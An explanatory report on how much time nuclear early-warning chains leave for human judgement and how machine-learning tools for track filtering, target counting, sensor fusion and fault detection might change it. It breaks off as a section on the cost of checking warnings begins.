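# Time for human judgement in AI-assisted early-warning systems

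## Where the minutes go between a launch and a decision

An early-warning system consists of the sensors, processing, communications and people that detect a threat and report it to those who must respond. Armed forces use such systems to detect missiles and aircraft, and civil authorities use them for tsunamis, earthquakes and storms. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, and someone must use part of that time to judge whether the warning is true. Acting on a false alarm, a warning of an attack or hazard that is not happening, can do serious harm.

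Nuclear missile warning is the hardest case. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, only the president can order a nuclear response, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces through systems called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. These systems are beginning to use machine learning, software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that artificial intelligence was "central" to modernising NC3 and that human judgement would remain the final authority. Specialists disagree about whether faster processing will leave more or less time for that judgement.

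### From heat plume to command centre

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect the heat from the burn. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the US Minuteman missile who became a leading critic of US alert practices, estimated the minute-by-minute timing of a Russian attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) puts the burn at four to seven minutes and satellite detection at about one minute after launch. His timetable is an informed reconstruction and not an official schedule, but later writers on the subject rely heavily on it.

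The satellites pass their data to ground stations for processing. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the stations then send the result at once to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian body in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

Strategic Command set out how this part of the chain should work in Strategic Instruction (SI) 534-16, a 111-page document issued in September 2011. It released a redacted copy to the Nautilus Institute in 2018 after a freedom-of-information request. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the institute's director (Hayes, 2026) warns that a newer instruction may have superseded this one and that newer computers and links may have replaced the equipment it describes, though he thinks the basic design still holds. The instruction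 is therefore a better guide to the order of the steps than to their present speed.

SI 534-16 splits warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means distinguishing an event such as a launch from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means analysing the event's characteristics, such as its location and compass bearing, to judge whether it threatens US interests. A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, interests and allies elsewhere. Planned American and Canadian launches go into a separate category. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer link or by voice, with enough detail on who, what, when and where for commanders to decide.

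Errors can enter at any of these steps. The drafters acknowledge that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Discrimination also has a limit that better processing does not remove. As Knight-Boyle points out, warning sensors cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one when the same type of missile can carry either. Crews cannot reliably predict the target of a hypersonic glide vehicle either, since it manoeuvres after it separates from its booster.

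Most of what the sensors detect is never escalated. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles for an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which receives the satellite data. During recent wars, the number has reached hundreds a day. Crews assess these events through a series of increasingly serious telephone conferences. The number of routine conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, and the number called to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold. Yet only six events in the record Hayes reproduces led to the more serious threat assessment conference.

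A person with the authority to do so must assess what remains after the sorting. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, and Strategic Command takes over if the responsible command cannot. Blair estimates that the warning teams must report by the fourth minute whether their initial confidence that a missile threat is real is "no", "medium" or "high". Hayes is struck by how often the drafters insist that the information passed upwards must be "unambiguous", and he objects that real information usually arrives degraded. The teams' use of a three-level confidence scale about three minutes after the first data arrive lends some support to his objection.

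Ground radars can confirm the satellite report by a different physical principle, but only once the missile rises into their field of view. Knight-Boyle puts this at roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on the launch point, and Blair at ten to fifteen. Saltini and colleagues write that a US alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. In Blair's timetable, however, the president is on the phone before the radars have reported anything, so this requirement can hardly apply to the first call.

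### The conference and the order

If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between the fourth and the ninth minute and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described to Knight-Boyle a "graduated set of activities" in which junior staff first bring in advisers to establish what is happening, then more senior people, and finally the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably connect the president immediately. Meanwhile, staff would be moving the president to a bunker, an aircraft or a motorcade with communications equipment.

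Around the ninth minute, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and recommends an option. Blair allows one minute for the briefing and recommendation. About a dozen senior officials, including the secretaries of defense and state, should also be on the call. Blair notes that some have failed to join in time during exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The president then has until about the seventeenth minute to deliberate.

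Knight-Boyle distinguishes this emergency conference from the formal nuclear decision conference, which the duty officer at the Pentagon opens once the president wants to discuss strike options. The president chooses from a short menu of prepared plans, or declines to choose. A military aide carries the menu and a communications device in a briefcase known as the "football". According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would help authenticate the order but is not in the chain of command for a launch.

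The steps after the president's decision are fast. The president proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon command centre converts the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Knight-Boyle allows one minute for that step, and Blair puts the message's transmission between the eighteenth and twentieth minutes. Missile crews then compare codes, set their targets, unlock the missiles and turn their keys. At Delta One, a Minuteman control centre responsible for ten silos, the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both keys, and a launch also needed a second "vote" from another control centre or an aircraft, according to the National Park Service. Even with these safeguards, the crew would have finished in less than five minutes.

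These safeguards stop an unauthorised launch but do little against a mistaken one, because the crews cannot see the warning data or judge whether the attack is real. All checks on the warning have to happen before the order goes out.

### Launch on warning and the deadline

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons based on sensor warnings, before the incoming warheads land. American officials also use the term "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. Blair held, however, that in practice commanders used "launch under attack" only for a launch delayed until they had some confirmation.

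A president's deadline for deciding depends on which weapons the response would use. Silo-based missiles sit at fixed points that an adversary can target, so a president who wants to use them must launch them before the incoming warheads arrive. The rest of the arsenal does not have to be launched before impact. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded, and bombers release their weapons eight to twelve hours after the attack began. A president may also wait for impact before deciding, and some critics want to make that the rule.

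Officials have argued since before the satellites existed over whether the interval is long enough. Around 1960 the US was building radars that would give about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. Planners at the National Security Council doubted that a warning system alone could justify firing missiles that nobody could call back. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told a senator in a 1961 reply that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. But having enough time for this sequence does not show that anyone should rely on it, and McNamara himself, by one witness's account, swore that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office.

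Infrared satellites came into service in the early 1970s and moved the first alert much closer to the launch. By 1979 the US war plan included an option to launch under attack. Harold Brown, secretary of defense at that point, had argued as early as 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive for Moscow. William Odom, a White House staff officer, wanted the option cancelled because he thought that warning systems were not good enough to establish that the missiles were under attack, and that the American warheads would fall on empty Soviet silos. An internal Carter administration critique objected to the time pressure, conceding that a president "could decide to retaliate in a few minutes" but denying that policy should oblige him to. Under President Reagan's directive, the United States would not depend irrevocably on launching on warning,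 but Soviet planners were to remain uncertain about whether it would do so. Later presidents kept the capability. The National Security Archive considers remarks by Vladimir Putin in 2018 strong evidence that Russia has a similar posture.

Brown's argument is about what an adversary believes beforehand and Odom's is about what a president can know when a warning arrives, so both can be right. That may be why the option has remained despite so much criticism.

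### A budget for the half-hour

A short calculation brings these steps together. Let F be the flight time of the incoming missile, a the time from its launch to the first alert, and e the time needed to transmit an order and carry it out. The decision window W, from the first alert to the last moment at which a decision can still be carried out, is

W = F − a − e

Not all of the window belongs to people. Let p be the further machine processing after the first alert and c the time spent on communication. The human time H, in which people can check the alarm and deliberate, is

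H = W − p − c

Blair's estimates give a value for every term. Russian warheads begin to land 27 to 30 minutes after launch, so a cautious calculation uses F = 27. The satellite warning comes at minute 1, so a = 1. The president announces a decision at minute 17 and the last missile leaves its silo at minute 27, so e = 10. Therefore W = 27 − 1 − 10 = 16 minutes. The initial assessment lasts from minute 1 to minute 4 (p = 3), and reaching the president takes until minute 9 (c = 5). This leaves H = 8 minutes, with one for the briefing and seven for deliberation.

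The result is less certain than it looks. Taking F as 30 instead of 27 adds three minutes to H. The value of p is an upper limit, since Blair gives a single block of time for the work of computers and warning crews together; if the crews' checking filled the whole block, H would be 11 even with F at 27. Communication may also take longer than five minutes in a real attack. SI 534-16 provides for a slower backup to the peacetime links, built to survive damage, and states that warning sent over it is expected to lose some timeliness.

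The largest uncertainty is in e, which depends on what "carried out" means. In Blair's timeline, the ICBMs launch over five minutes, from minute 22 to minute 27. If launching the first missile were enough, e would be five minutes, or three on the fastest figures in Knight-Boyle, which allow one minute to send the order and two to fire. A 1975 RAND study, among the records the National Security Archive posted, put Minuteman missiles at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The deadline is therefore gradual. Each further minute of deliberation after minute 17 puts more of the silo force at risk, and a president could choose to accept that risk for a better answer.

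Other estimates of the president's share vary a good deal. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of six minutes. Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate of less than ten, counted from the first notification. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and not a false alarm, and the time needed to launch the missiles. Much of the disagreement probably comes from counting from different starting points. In Blair's timetable, a president who waited for radar confirmation would get it between minutes 10 and 15, leaving two to seven minutes to decide. An estimate of seven minutes to deliberate on satellite data alone is therefore compatible with an estimate of two minutes on confirmed data.

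### Shorter flights

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast has a shorter distance to travel, and it can save more time by flying low. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) of the time could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away on these low paths, with flight times comparable to the time an ICBM force needs to launch. Lewis's *Night of Murder* gives a flight time to the United States of about ten minutes for the most extreme case of this kind.

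With F = 10, a = 1 and Blair's e = 10, the window is minus one minute, so the warheads land before the salvo is launched. The fastest figure, e = 3, gives W = 6, but assessment and communication at the pace Blair assumes would need eight minutes, so human time is still below zero. However, Gronlund and Wright found that hitting hardened targets such as missile silos on a depressed trajectory would require a manoeuvring warhead, so the immediate danger was to bombers and other softer targets. In *Depressed Trajectories*, the CIA (1982) also judged that Soviet crews were unlikely to fly such trajectories at all. It considered it more plausible that they would move a few submarines closer and use ordinary trajectories, which would shorten flight times less. Ten minutes is therefore a lower bound, not an expected value. Stealthy cruise missiles launched off the coast could be worse still, since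 in Blair's view the sensors would probably miss them for their entire flight, leaving no alert and therefore no window.

Missile flights between India and Pakistan would normally be short. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculated that they could take as little as 300 seconds. Lewis gives about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and under six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad. According to Scientific American, an early-warning radar of the type India imported from Israel could detect a missile and fix its course within 110 seconds of launch. In a 300-second flight, that leaves 190 seconds for everything else. Public estimates of e are lacking for both countries, but using the fastest American figure of three minutes would leave ten seconds.

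| Estimates in minutes | ICBM, Russia to United States | SLBM on a depressed path | Ballistic missile, Pakistan to India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time F | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| First alert a | 1 | 1 (assumed) | 1.8 |
| Order and execution e | 10 (whole salvo) | 3 (first missile) | 3 (US figure, first missile) |
| Decision window W | 16 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Processing p | 3 | 3 (assumed) | no estimate |
| Communication c | 5 | 5 (assumed) | no estimate |
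| Human time H | 8 | −2 | none |

Command arrangements in India and Pakistan make it harder to reach a decision in the time available. Saltini and colleagues describe collective bodies on both sides, India's with a political council and an executive council and Pakistan's under its prime minister. Collective control guards against one person's rashness, but convening a council takes longer than reaching one president. The two countries also face different missile flight times. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* estimates that India's supersonic BrahMos cruise missile would reach Pakistani territory in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's slower cruise missiles would take ten to fifteen minutes to reach India.

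Lewis thinks it extremely unlikely that word of a launch would reach either prime minister before the missile did. Mian and colleagues think the warning time is at best enough to confirm that the signal is genuine, leaving no time for consultation. Any response before impact would have to be predetermined and automatic, and they see a significant likelihood that false alarms would cause accidental nuclear war if either country adopted a launch-on-warning policy with such a response.

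## What machine learning does in a warning system

In Blair's timetable, computers and warning crews share the three minutes (p) between the first alert and the first assessment. Machine learning could shorten that time. A model that predicted launches could in principle also make the first alert (a) earlier.

Engineers build such a model by giving a program many examples with known answers. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the answers, then applies the same calculations to new data. Running a finished model usually takes a fraction of a second, so most of the time it can save is time people would have spent examining data, comparing sources or waiting for clearer evidence.

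### Rejecting false tracks

Warning software joins successive detections of a hot spot into a track, an estimated path with a speed and an altitude. Many hot spots are not missiles. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States first launched in 1970, also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

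The official figures come from *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), written for Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These numbers imply only five or six real events a month, but Hayes cites six to 20 missiles for a single quiet shift at Buckley. The two counts probably use different definitions, so the false-alarm ratio is a rough indication of clutter and not a reliable base rate.

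Northrop Grumman developed a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that succeeded the Defense Support Program. In 2022 it won an internal Space Force competition and $3 million towards a budget of $5.4 million. The company trained the model on archived SBIRS tracks that analysts knew to be real or false. Each track has dozens of measured features, such as motion, speed and altitude. The model computes which group a new track resembles and labels it real or false in real time. Crews therefore spend less time examining and dismissing tracks.

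Sodders reports that, in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks, the method cut false tracks by 80% without discarding a real event. That would leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. *Ground Systems*, an undated Northrop Grumman web page, claims a 70% cut, which would leave about 360.

Accounts also differ on what happens to a track the model rejects. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events presented to operators. Stengel said that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, marked as probably not a missile. Removing tracks saves more time but hides any missile that the model wrongly rejects. Labelling keeps that missile on the screen, but the operator still has a long list to work through, though the most likely tracks can come first.

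Ground radars have a similar problem with clutter. A 2020 contract abstract on Inknowvation, a database of research awards, describes prototype algorithms to limit the effect of non-threat objects on missile-defence radars. By then the contractor had shown only that the approach was feasible on a substitute problem.

### Identifying and counting missiles

Once a track looks real, crews need to know what kind of missile it is. A classifier compares the track and the brightness of the exhaust plume over time with known examples, then returns a probability for each type of missile. Brightness helps identify the type because engines differ in thrust, fuel and burn time, and a missile with several stages dims briefly when one stage drops away and the next ignites. The type indicates the missile's range and narrows down its possible targets, which speeds up discrimination. However, even a perfect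 classifier would not answer the question Knight-Boyle raised about missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

Counting objects is harder because a telescope blurs each distant point of heat into a small disc, and the discs of objects close together merge into one blob. A detector then reports one object where there may be five, and nothing in its output indicates the mistake. To get an accurate count, crews would have to wait for the objects to move apart or for a sensor with finer resolution to observe them. Separating the objects in the blurred image would shorten that wait.

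Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTA-Net++*, trained a model to do this. The model takes an infrared image of 11 by 11 pixels and estimates how many objects the blob contains. It uses that number to constrain its reconstruction, because very different arrangements of objects can produce almost the same blob. It divides each pixel into a three-by-three grid, assigns objects to cells and estimates how far each object lies from the centre of its cell. It outputs the number of objects and the position and brightness of each.

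The model counted the objects correctly in 97% of test images containing one to five objects, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. With nine objects, accuracy fell to about 60%. All the images were simulated, and the main test set contained no noise. Xu and colleagues argue that simulation is the only option, since nobody can label a real blob with details the sensor failed to resolve.

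The simulation may make counting too easy, though, because every object has a brightness between 220 and 250 units. Two objects total 440 to 500 units and three total 660 to 750, and the ranges do not overlap for any number up to five. If nearly all the light falls inside the image, total brightness alone would be enough to count the objects. Real warheads, decoys and debris would probably vary much more in brightness.

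*Beyond Unfolding* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for speed. It processed 122,522 images a second on a single graphics card, about 60 times as many as a standard method. But the standard method already took only about half a millisecond per image (2,127 a second), so no crew would notice the difference on a single image. The gain would matter for processing many blobs at once or for running the model on small hardware. The fast model was also much less precise than the later DISTA-Net++, scoring 45.5% against 87.5% on a combined measure of detection and positioning. An earlier paper, *SeqCSIST* (2025), extended the same task from single images to sequences.

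### Fusing sensors and scoring confidence

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. The software first matches reports of the same object by their times, positions and movements. It then merges them, normally giving more weight to the more precise sensors. Machine learning can help with the matching when the data are incomplete or of different kinds, such as a radar track and a written intelligence report. The result is a single track, often with a confidence score. This saves analysts time comparing separate displays, but an error shared by several sensors can remain after the merger.

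The most detailed public specification for such a system comes from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In September 2026 it asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times, DIU wrote in the solicitation that existing tools have trouble distinguishing closely spaced objects, following emerging threats and keeping threat models up to date. The new software would take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. It should detect and classify threats and attribute them to a source, even when the data are degraded.

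The solicitation sets a limit of five seconds, with a goal of two, between the arrival of data and the moment a user can see or query the result. This delay is only part of p, which also includes the time before the data reach the software and the time people need to read the display and assess it. Public accounts of the solicitation do not give the delay of the current tools, so outsiders cannot calculate the time saved.

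ExecutiveGov (2026) gives a normal data flow of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, roughly that of one compressed video stream, so other systems would probably have reduced the raw sensor data before it reached the software. The software must also handle bursts of about five gigabytes a minute, some 170 to 250 times the normal flow. A large attack would presumably cause such a burst, so a demonstration at the normal rate would show little about the delay during an attack.

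The output would be alerts with confidence scores, which could support any of three workflows. With an analyst in the loop, a person has to approve a step before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervisor intervenes. An automated workflow needs neither approval nor a supervisor. DIU also wants direct connections to other machines "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Command and control includes tasks such as pointing another sensor at an object, so this need not mean automatic weapons release. But because the same product would permit all three workflows, the people who configure it would determine how much checking takes place.

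Companies had until 24 September to respond. They will have to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, and a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition. An unclassified test can measure delay well enough, but it is a weaker test of accuracy because the most relevant data on foreign missiles are secret.

### Spotting faulty sensors

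A strange reading may come from a missile or from a fault in the satellite, and crews have to rule out the fault before they trust the reading. Satellites constantly transmit data on their power, temperature, propulsion and instruments. Conventional software raises an alarm when one value crosses a fixed threshold. A learned model instead computes the normal pattern across many values and flags departures from it, even when no single value is out of range. This could shorten the search for a malfunction during an alert.

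The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and Google are developing a tool of this kind for large groups of satellites in low orbit. *Aerospace, Google apply AI to satellite anomaly detection for LEO constellations*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes how the tool links a flagged signal to recent events, such as instrument activity or conditions in space, so that engineers do not have to compare separate systems by hand. A later report, *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*, describes the tool as still a proof of concept, with operators remaining responsible for judging each anomaly. The developers did not design it specifically for missile-warning satellites, but the method would apply to them.

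### Predicting a launch before it happens

All the stages so far begin after a launch. A predictive model would look for preparations, such as movements of mobile launchers, changes in communications or submarines leaving port, and estimate the probability of an attack. An alert before launch would make *a* negative in the formula for the decision window. If it came one hour before, the window would grow from 16 minutes to 77 (27 + 60 − 10), a far larger gain than any other stage could offer.

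Models have the least data to learn from when predicting an attack before launch. No country has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack, so there are no examples of the preparations for one. Exercises and test launches are poor substitutes because an adversary may prepare for an exercise in much the same way as for war. The adversary may also not yet have decided to attack when the model makes its prediction. Radar cannot confirm the prediction before a launch, and leaders who respond to it by dispersing bombers or raising alert levels could alarm the adversary.

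Public programmes come close to this idea but do not reach it. DIU has solicited software that uncovers "predictive threat behaviors", which could mean forecasting either a launch or a missile's path after launch. *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* (Erwin, 2026) reports that the Space Force increasingly relies on commercial data and artificial intelligence to predict whether foreign satellites could threaten American ones. Satellites follow observable orbits and operators see many manoeuvres each year, so a model has a record to learn from, which it lacks for nuclear attack.

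### What is in service

Northrop Grumman's false-track software should have been the first clear case of machine learning in US missile warning. Sodders gave the second quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2025, as the date for operational acceptance. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the company would integrate it into the SBIRS ground stations, with use starting in 2025. There appears to be no public announcement that this happened, and the company still calls the software a "concept" on its page. The Space Force may have accepted it quietly, absorbed it into another system or dropped it.

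In the meantime, the ground system changed. In September 2025 the squadron at Buckley accepted new processing software from a programme called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), which handles data from SBIRS and will handle data from its successors. Space Operations Command said the software improved speed, accuracy and protection against cyber-attack but did not mention machine learning. FORGE can take in components from other programmes, so the Northrop software could have entered service that way, but the acceptance notice is not evidence that it did.

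Not all algorithms use machine learning, and software can be faster or more automatic without containing a learned model. The Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which the Space Force has accepted for missile warning, distinguishes lethal from non-lethal objects. Combat Forces Command attributes its performance to solid-state radar technology and "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms", a description that fits conventional methods at least as well as learned ones.

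Other projects are further from use. The Space Force has made an initial award for satellites that track aircraft and other airborne threats. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Space Force expands space-based airborne tracking program* lists artificial intelligence in ground processing among the planned components. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* projects a first constellation by 2028. Jamison (2026) reports in *Space Force to Advance Data-Driven Space Operations With Stanford-Based AI Accelerator* that a Space Force research programme at Stanford University opened in May 2026 with discussions of sensor fusion and shorter decision cycles.

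The Pentagon's official strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all its forces includes nuclear command, at least on paper. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the strategy as having three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and relying on artificial intelligence mainly for the second. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Progress is difficult to judge from outside, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring it.

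| Status in October 2026 | Programme | Role of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded | FORGE processing software | None announced |
| Fielded | Long Range Discrimination Radar | None announced |
| Contracted, outcome unconfirmed | Northrop Grumman false-track software | Central |
| Contracted, first satellites by 2028 | Space-based tracking of airborne threats | Planned for ground processing |
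| Proposed | DIU's Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Central |
| Research | Aerospace Corporation and Google fault detection | Central |
| Research | Chinese models for separating infrared targets | Central |
| Unknown | Russian and Chinese warning systems in service | Unknown |

The evidence from China consists of research. Both new papers on separating infrared targets name early warning as an application. Two of the researchers behind DISTA-Net++ work at the National University of Defense Technology, and one researcher behind the faster model works at the Beijing Institute of Astronautical Systems Engineering. But civilian science foundations funded much of the work, and the teams released their code publicly. The papers show that Chinese researchers with military connections are working on the problem, but do not establish that China's warning system uses the results. Russia's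 use of machine learning in missile warning is even less clear.

### How the models fail

The shortage of real attacks affects testing as much as training. The genuine tracks in an archive come from test flights, space launches and conventional missiles in regional wars. A massive nuclear strike would look different, with hundreds of launches at once and perhaps damaged sensors. Even for ordinary launches, the false-track study may have tested few real tracks. If its 100,000 tracks had the operational mix of one real event to 1,200 false alarms, only about 83 were real. A model that missed 3.5% of real missiles would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of detecting all 83. The study may have included a larger share of real tracks, but Sodders gives no number.

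Models also tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data. Stengel acknowledged that when a country modifies a missile or builds a new one, developers must add it to the training scenarios. Until they do, the software compares the new weapon with old ones. New sensors create the same difficulty. The Space Force retired the last Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026 and is preparing to field a new generation, and a model trained on SBIRS archives may need retraining before it works equally well on data from the new sensors.

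A good result on clean data is a poor guide to performance on a dim and distant target. Zhai and colleagues trained their model on images with very little random noise, then increased the noise to 20 times the highest training level. The model's score fell from 45.5% to 37.1%. A rival method scored 45.2% on clean images but only 20.9% at the lowest noise level they tried. When they simulated the graininess of very faint light, every method they compared lost about half its score.

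An adversary can create unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Someone who knew which features a filter relies on could design a missile to resemble the tracks it rejects, or a decoy to resemble a missile. A large rocket engine is difficult to hide from an infrared sensor, which limits the first approach. Decoys are a greater concern after the engines stop, because in space a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If the two produce identical readings, software cannot separate them. DIU is therefore also looking for better measurements, and in February 2026 it asked industry for sensors that could tell decoys from real missile threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

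Finally, a confidence score may not match the model's accuracy. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten alerts scored at 90% are real. Calibration depends on the mix of real and false tracks. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of each, and its scores are perfectly calibrated for that mix. Among tracks scoring 90%, there are nine real ones for each false one. In operation, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, there would be nine real tracks at that score for every 1,200 false ones, so an alert marked "90%" would be real less than 1% of the time.

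Developers can correct for this if they know the true mix. For ordinary launches they can estimate it from past records, but for a nuclear attack they have no frequency to use. The score on such an alert would depend on an assumption about how likely an attack was beforehand. An officer with a few minutes to assess the alert could not check that assumption from the number on the screen.

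## Whether faster machines leave people more time

The main argument for using machine learning in nuclear warning is that it could save time. Once a missile is in flight, the longer staff take to work out what is happening, the less time the president has to decide what to do. Software that helped staff assess the situation faster would leave more time for that decision.

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staff member, argued in a January 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington that faster machines could give people more time. Artificial intelligence (AI) could "expand the decision space for the human decision maker", she said, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. She thought the United States should use any software that could classify a missile or work out its path faster, and leave people to do what they do best.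 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had argued a few months earlier that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage". His phrase is more ambiguous, because a commander can gain an advantage over an opponent by deciding either more carefully or sooner, and deciding sooner uses up the time that Mineiro wanted to create.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation, if used well, could make nuclear operations more reliable and "buy more time for decision-makers in a crisis", but that if used badly it could make warning systems harder to understand and tempt people to surrender their judgement. They had mainly older, rule-based software in mind, and they considered machine learning too immature for nuclear operations and expected cautious governments to adopt it late. Strategic Command's description of AI as "central"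 to modernising NC3 suggests that they overestimated this caution, at least as far as plans go.

In the 2025 debate, Scharre, who opposed Mineiro, cited the lack of training data and also warned that a system might perform well for years in peacetime and then fail in a crisis, after its users had stopped questioning it. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, shares the hope that faster warning would give leaders time to de-escalate, but fears that operators would have too little time or information to challenge a wrong output.

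### The volume of alerts

Recent wars offer the best evidence that warning crews need help. On 13 April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes how the crews worked that night, and quotes a major at the Combined Space Operations Center in California who recalled "sheer chaos". Three tones announced each new track, and about half a dozen people worked on it. They checked its trajectory and profile, a second experienced operator confirmed the result, and the crew notified the California centre, where staff worked out which sites were at risk and began telephoning.

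Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, who commanded the Space Force's component for joint operations, later said that forces got the warning they needed but that the system "wasn't good enough" and "there was latency in it", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*. The defence caused some of the extra work, because interceptors showed up as additional tracks and their collisions produced further events, according to *Missile Defense*, a panel transcript from the Air & Space Forces Association.

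Hayes describes six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift and hundreds a day in war, but this jump is hard to verify. He took the quiet-shift figure from an online video, and he notes that no public record shows how many events crews now detect and dismiss each day. According to official figures in *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* (Shafran, 2026), the centre handled more than 7,700 missile events and 190 space launches in about two years, amid a 76% surge in operations. Shafran does not say which period the surge is measured against. The missile events average ten or eleven a day, so a command that staffed for the average would be badly short of people during a barrage.

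People who receive warnings can also have many to handle. News' *US airmen faced 1,200 alert conditions during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports 1,200 "Alarm Red" conditions, the signal for an imminent or actual attack, among US Air Force personnel in the war with Iran. If all of them fell within the operation's 38 days of combat missions, there were about 32 a day across the region.

Delays also accumulate when tracks arrive faster than crews can process them. In an invented example, a new track appears every ten seconds for ten minutes, and a single crew needs one minute for each. The crew would reach the sixtieth track about 49 minutes after it appeared. If software cut the work to ten seconds a track, there would be no queue, and the crew would reach the last track as soon as it appeared. Real centres have several crews and can take urgent tracks first, which would shorten the wait.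 Even so, sorting by machine during a barrage can shorten waits by far more than the time it saves on each track.

Jon Hill, a former director of the US Missile Defense Agency, hoped that machine learning would take over tedious tasks and let operators "think about fighting the battle, not fighting the system", according to The Watch, a military journal.

The load can also be reduced without automation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* reports that the Space Force used the April attack as a benchmark for training and learned to add staff when intelligence pointed to an attack. It also cut the time for developing and fielding a software update to less than a week. The automated method is not always faster, either. DVIDS's profile of a Space Force operator, *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, credits her with beating an automated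 task every time, which made missile reports faster and more accurate. The profile is publicity and doesn't name the task or give the number of trials, but commanders would be wise to measure how much time automation saves before counting on it.

### The cost of checking

Crews can let software dismiss most clutter without much further thought, but they cannot treat a warning that might lead to a nuclear launch the same way. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that faster machines will not give people more time to judge these warnings.

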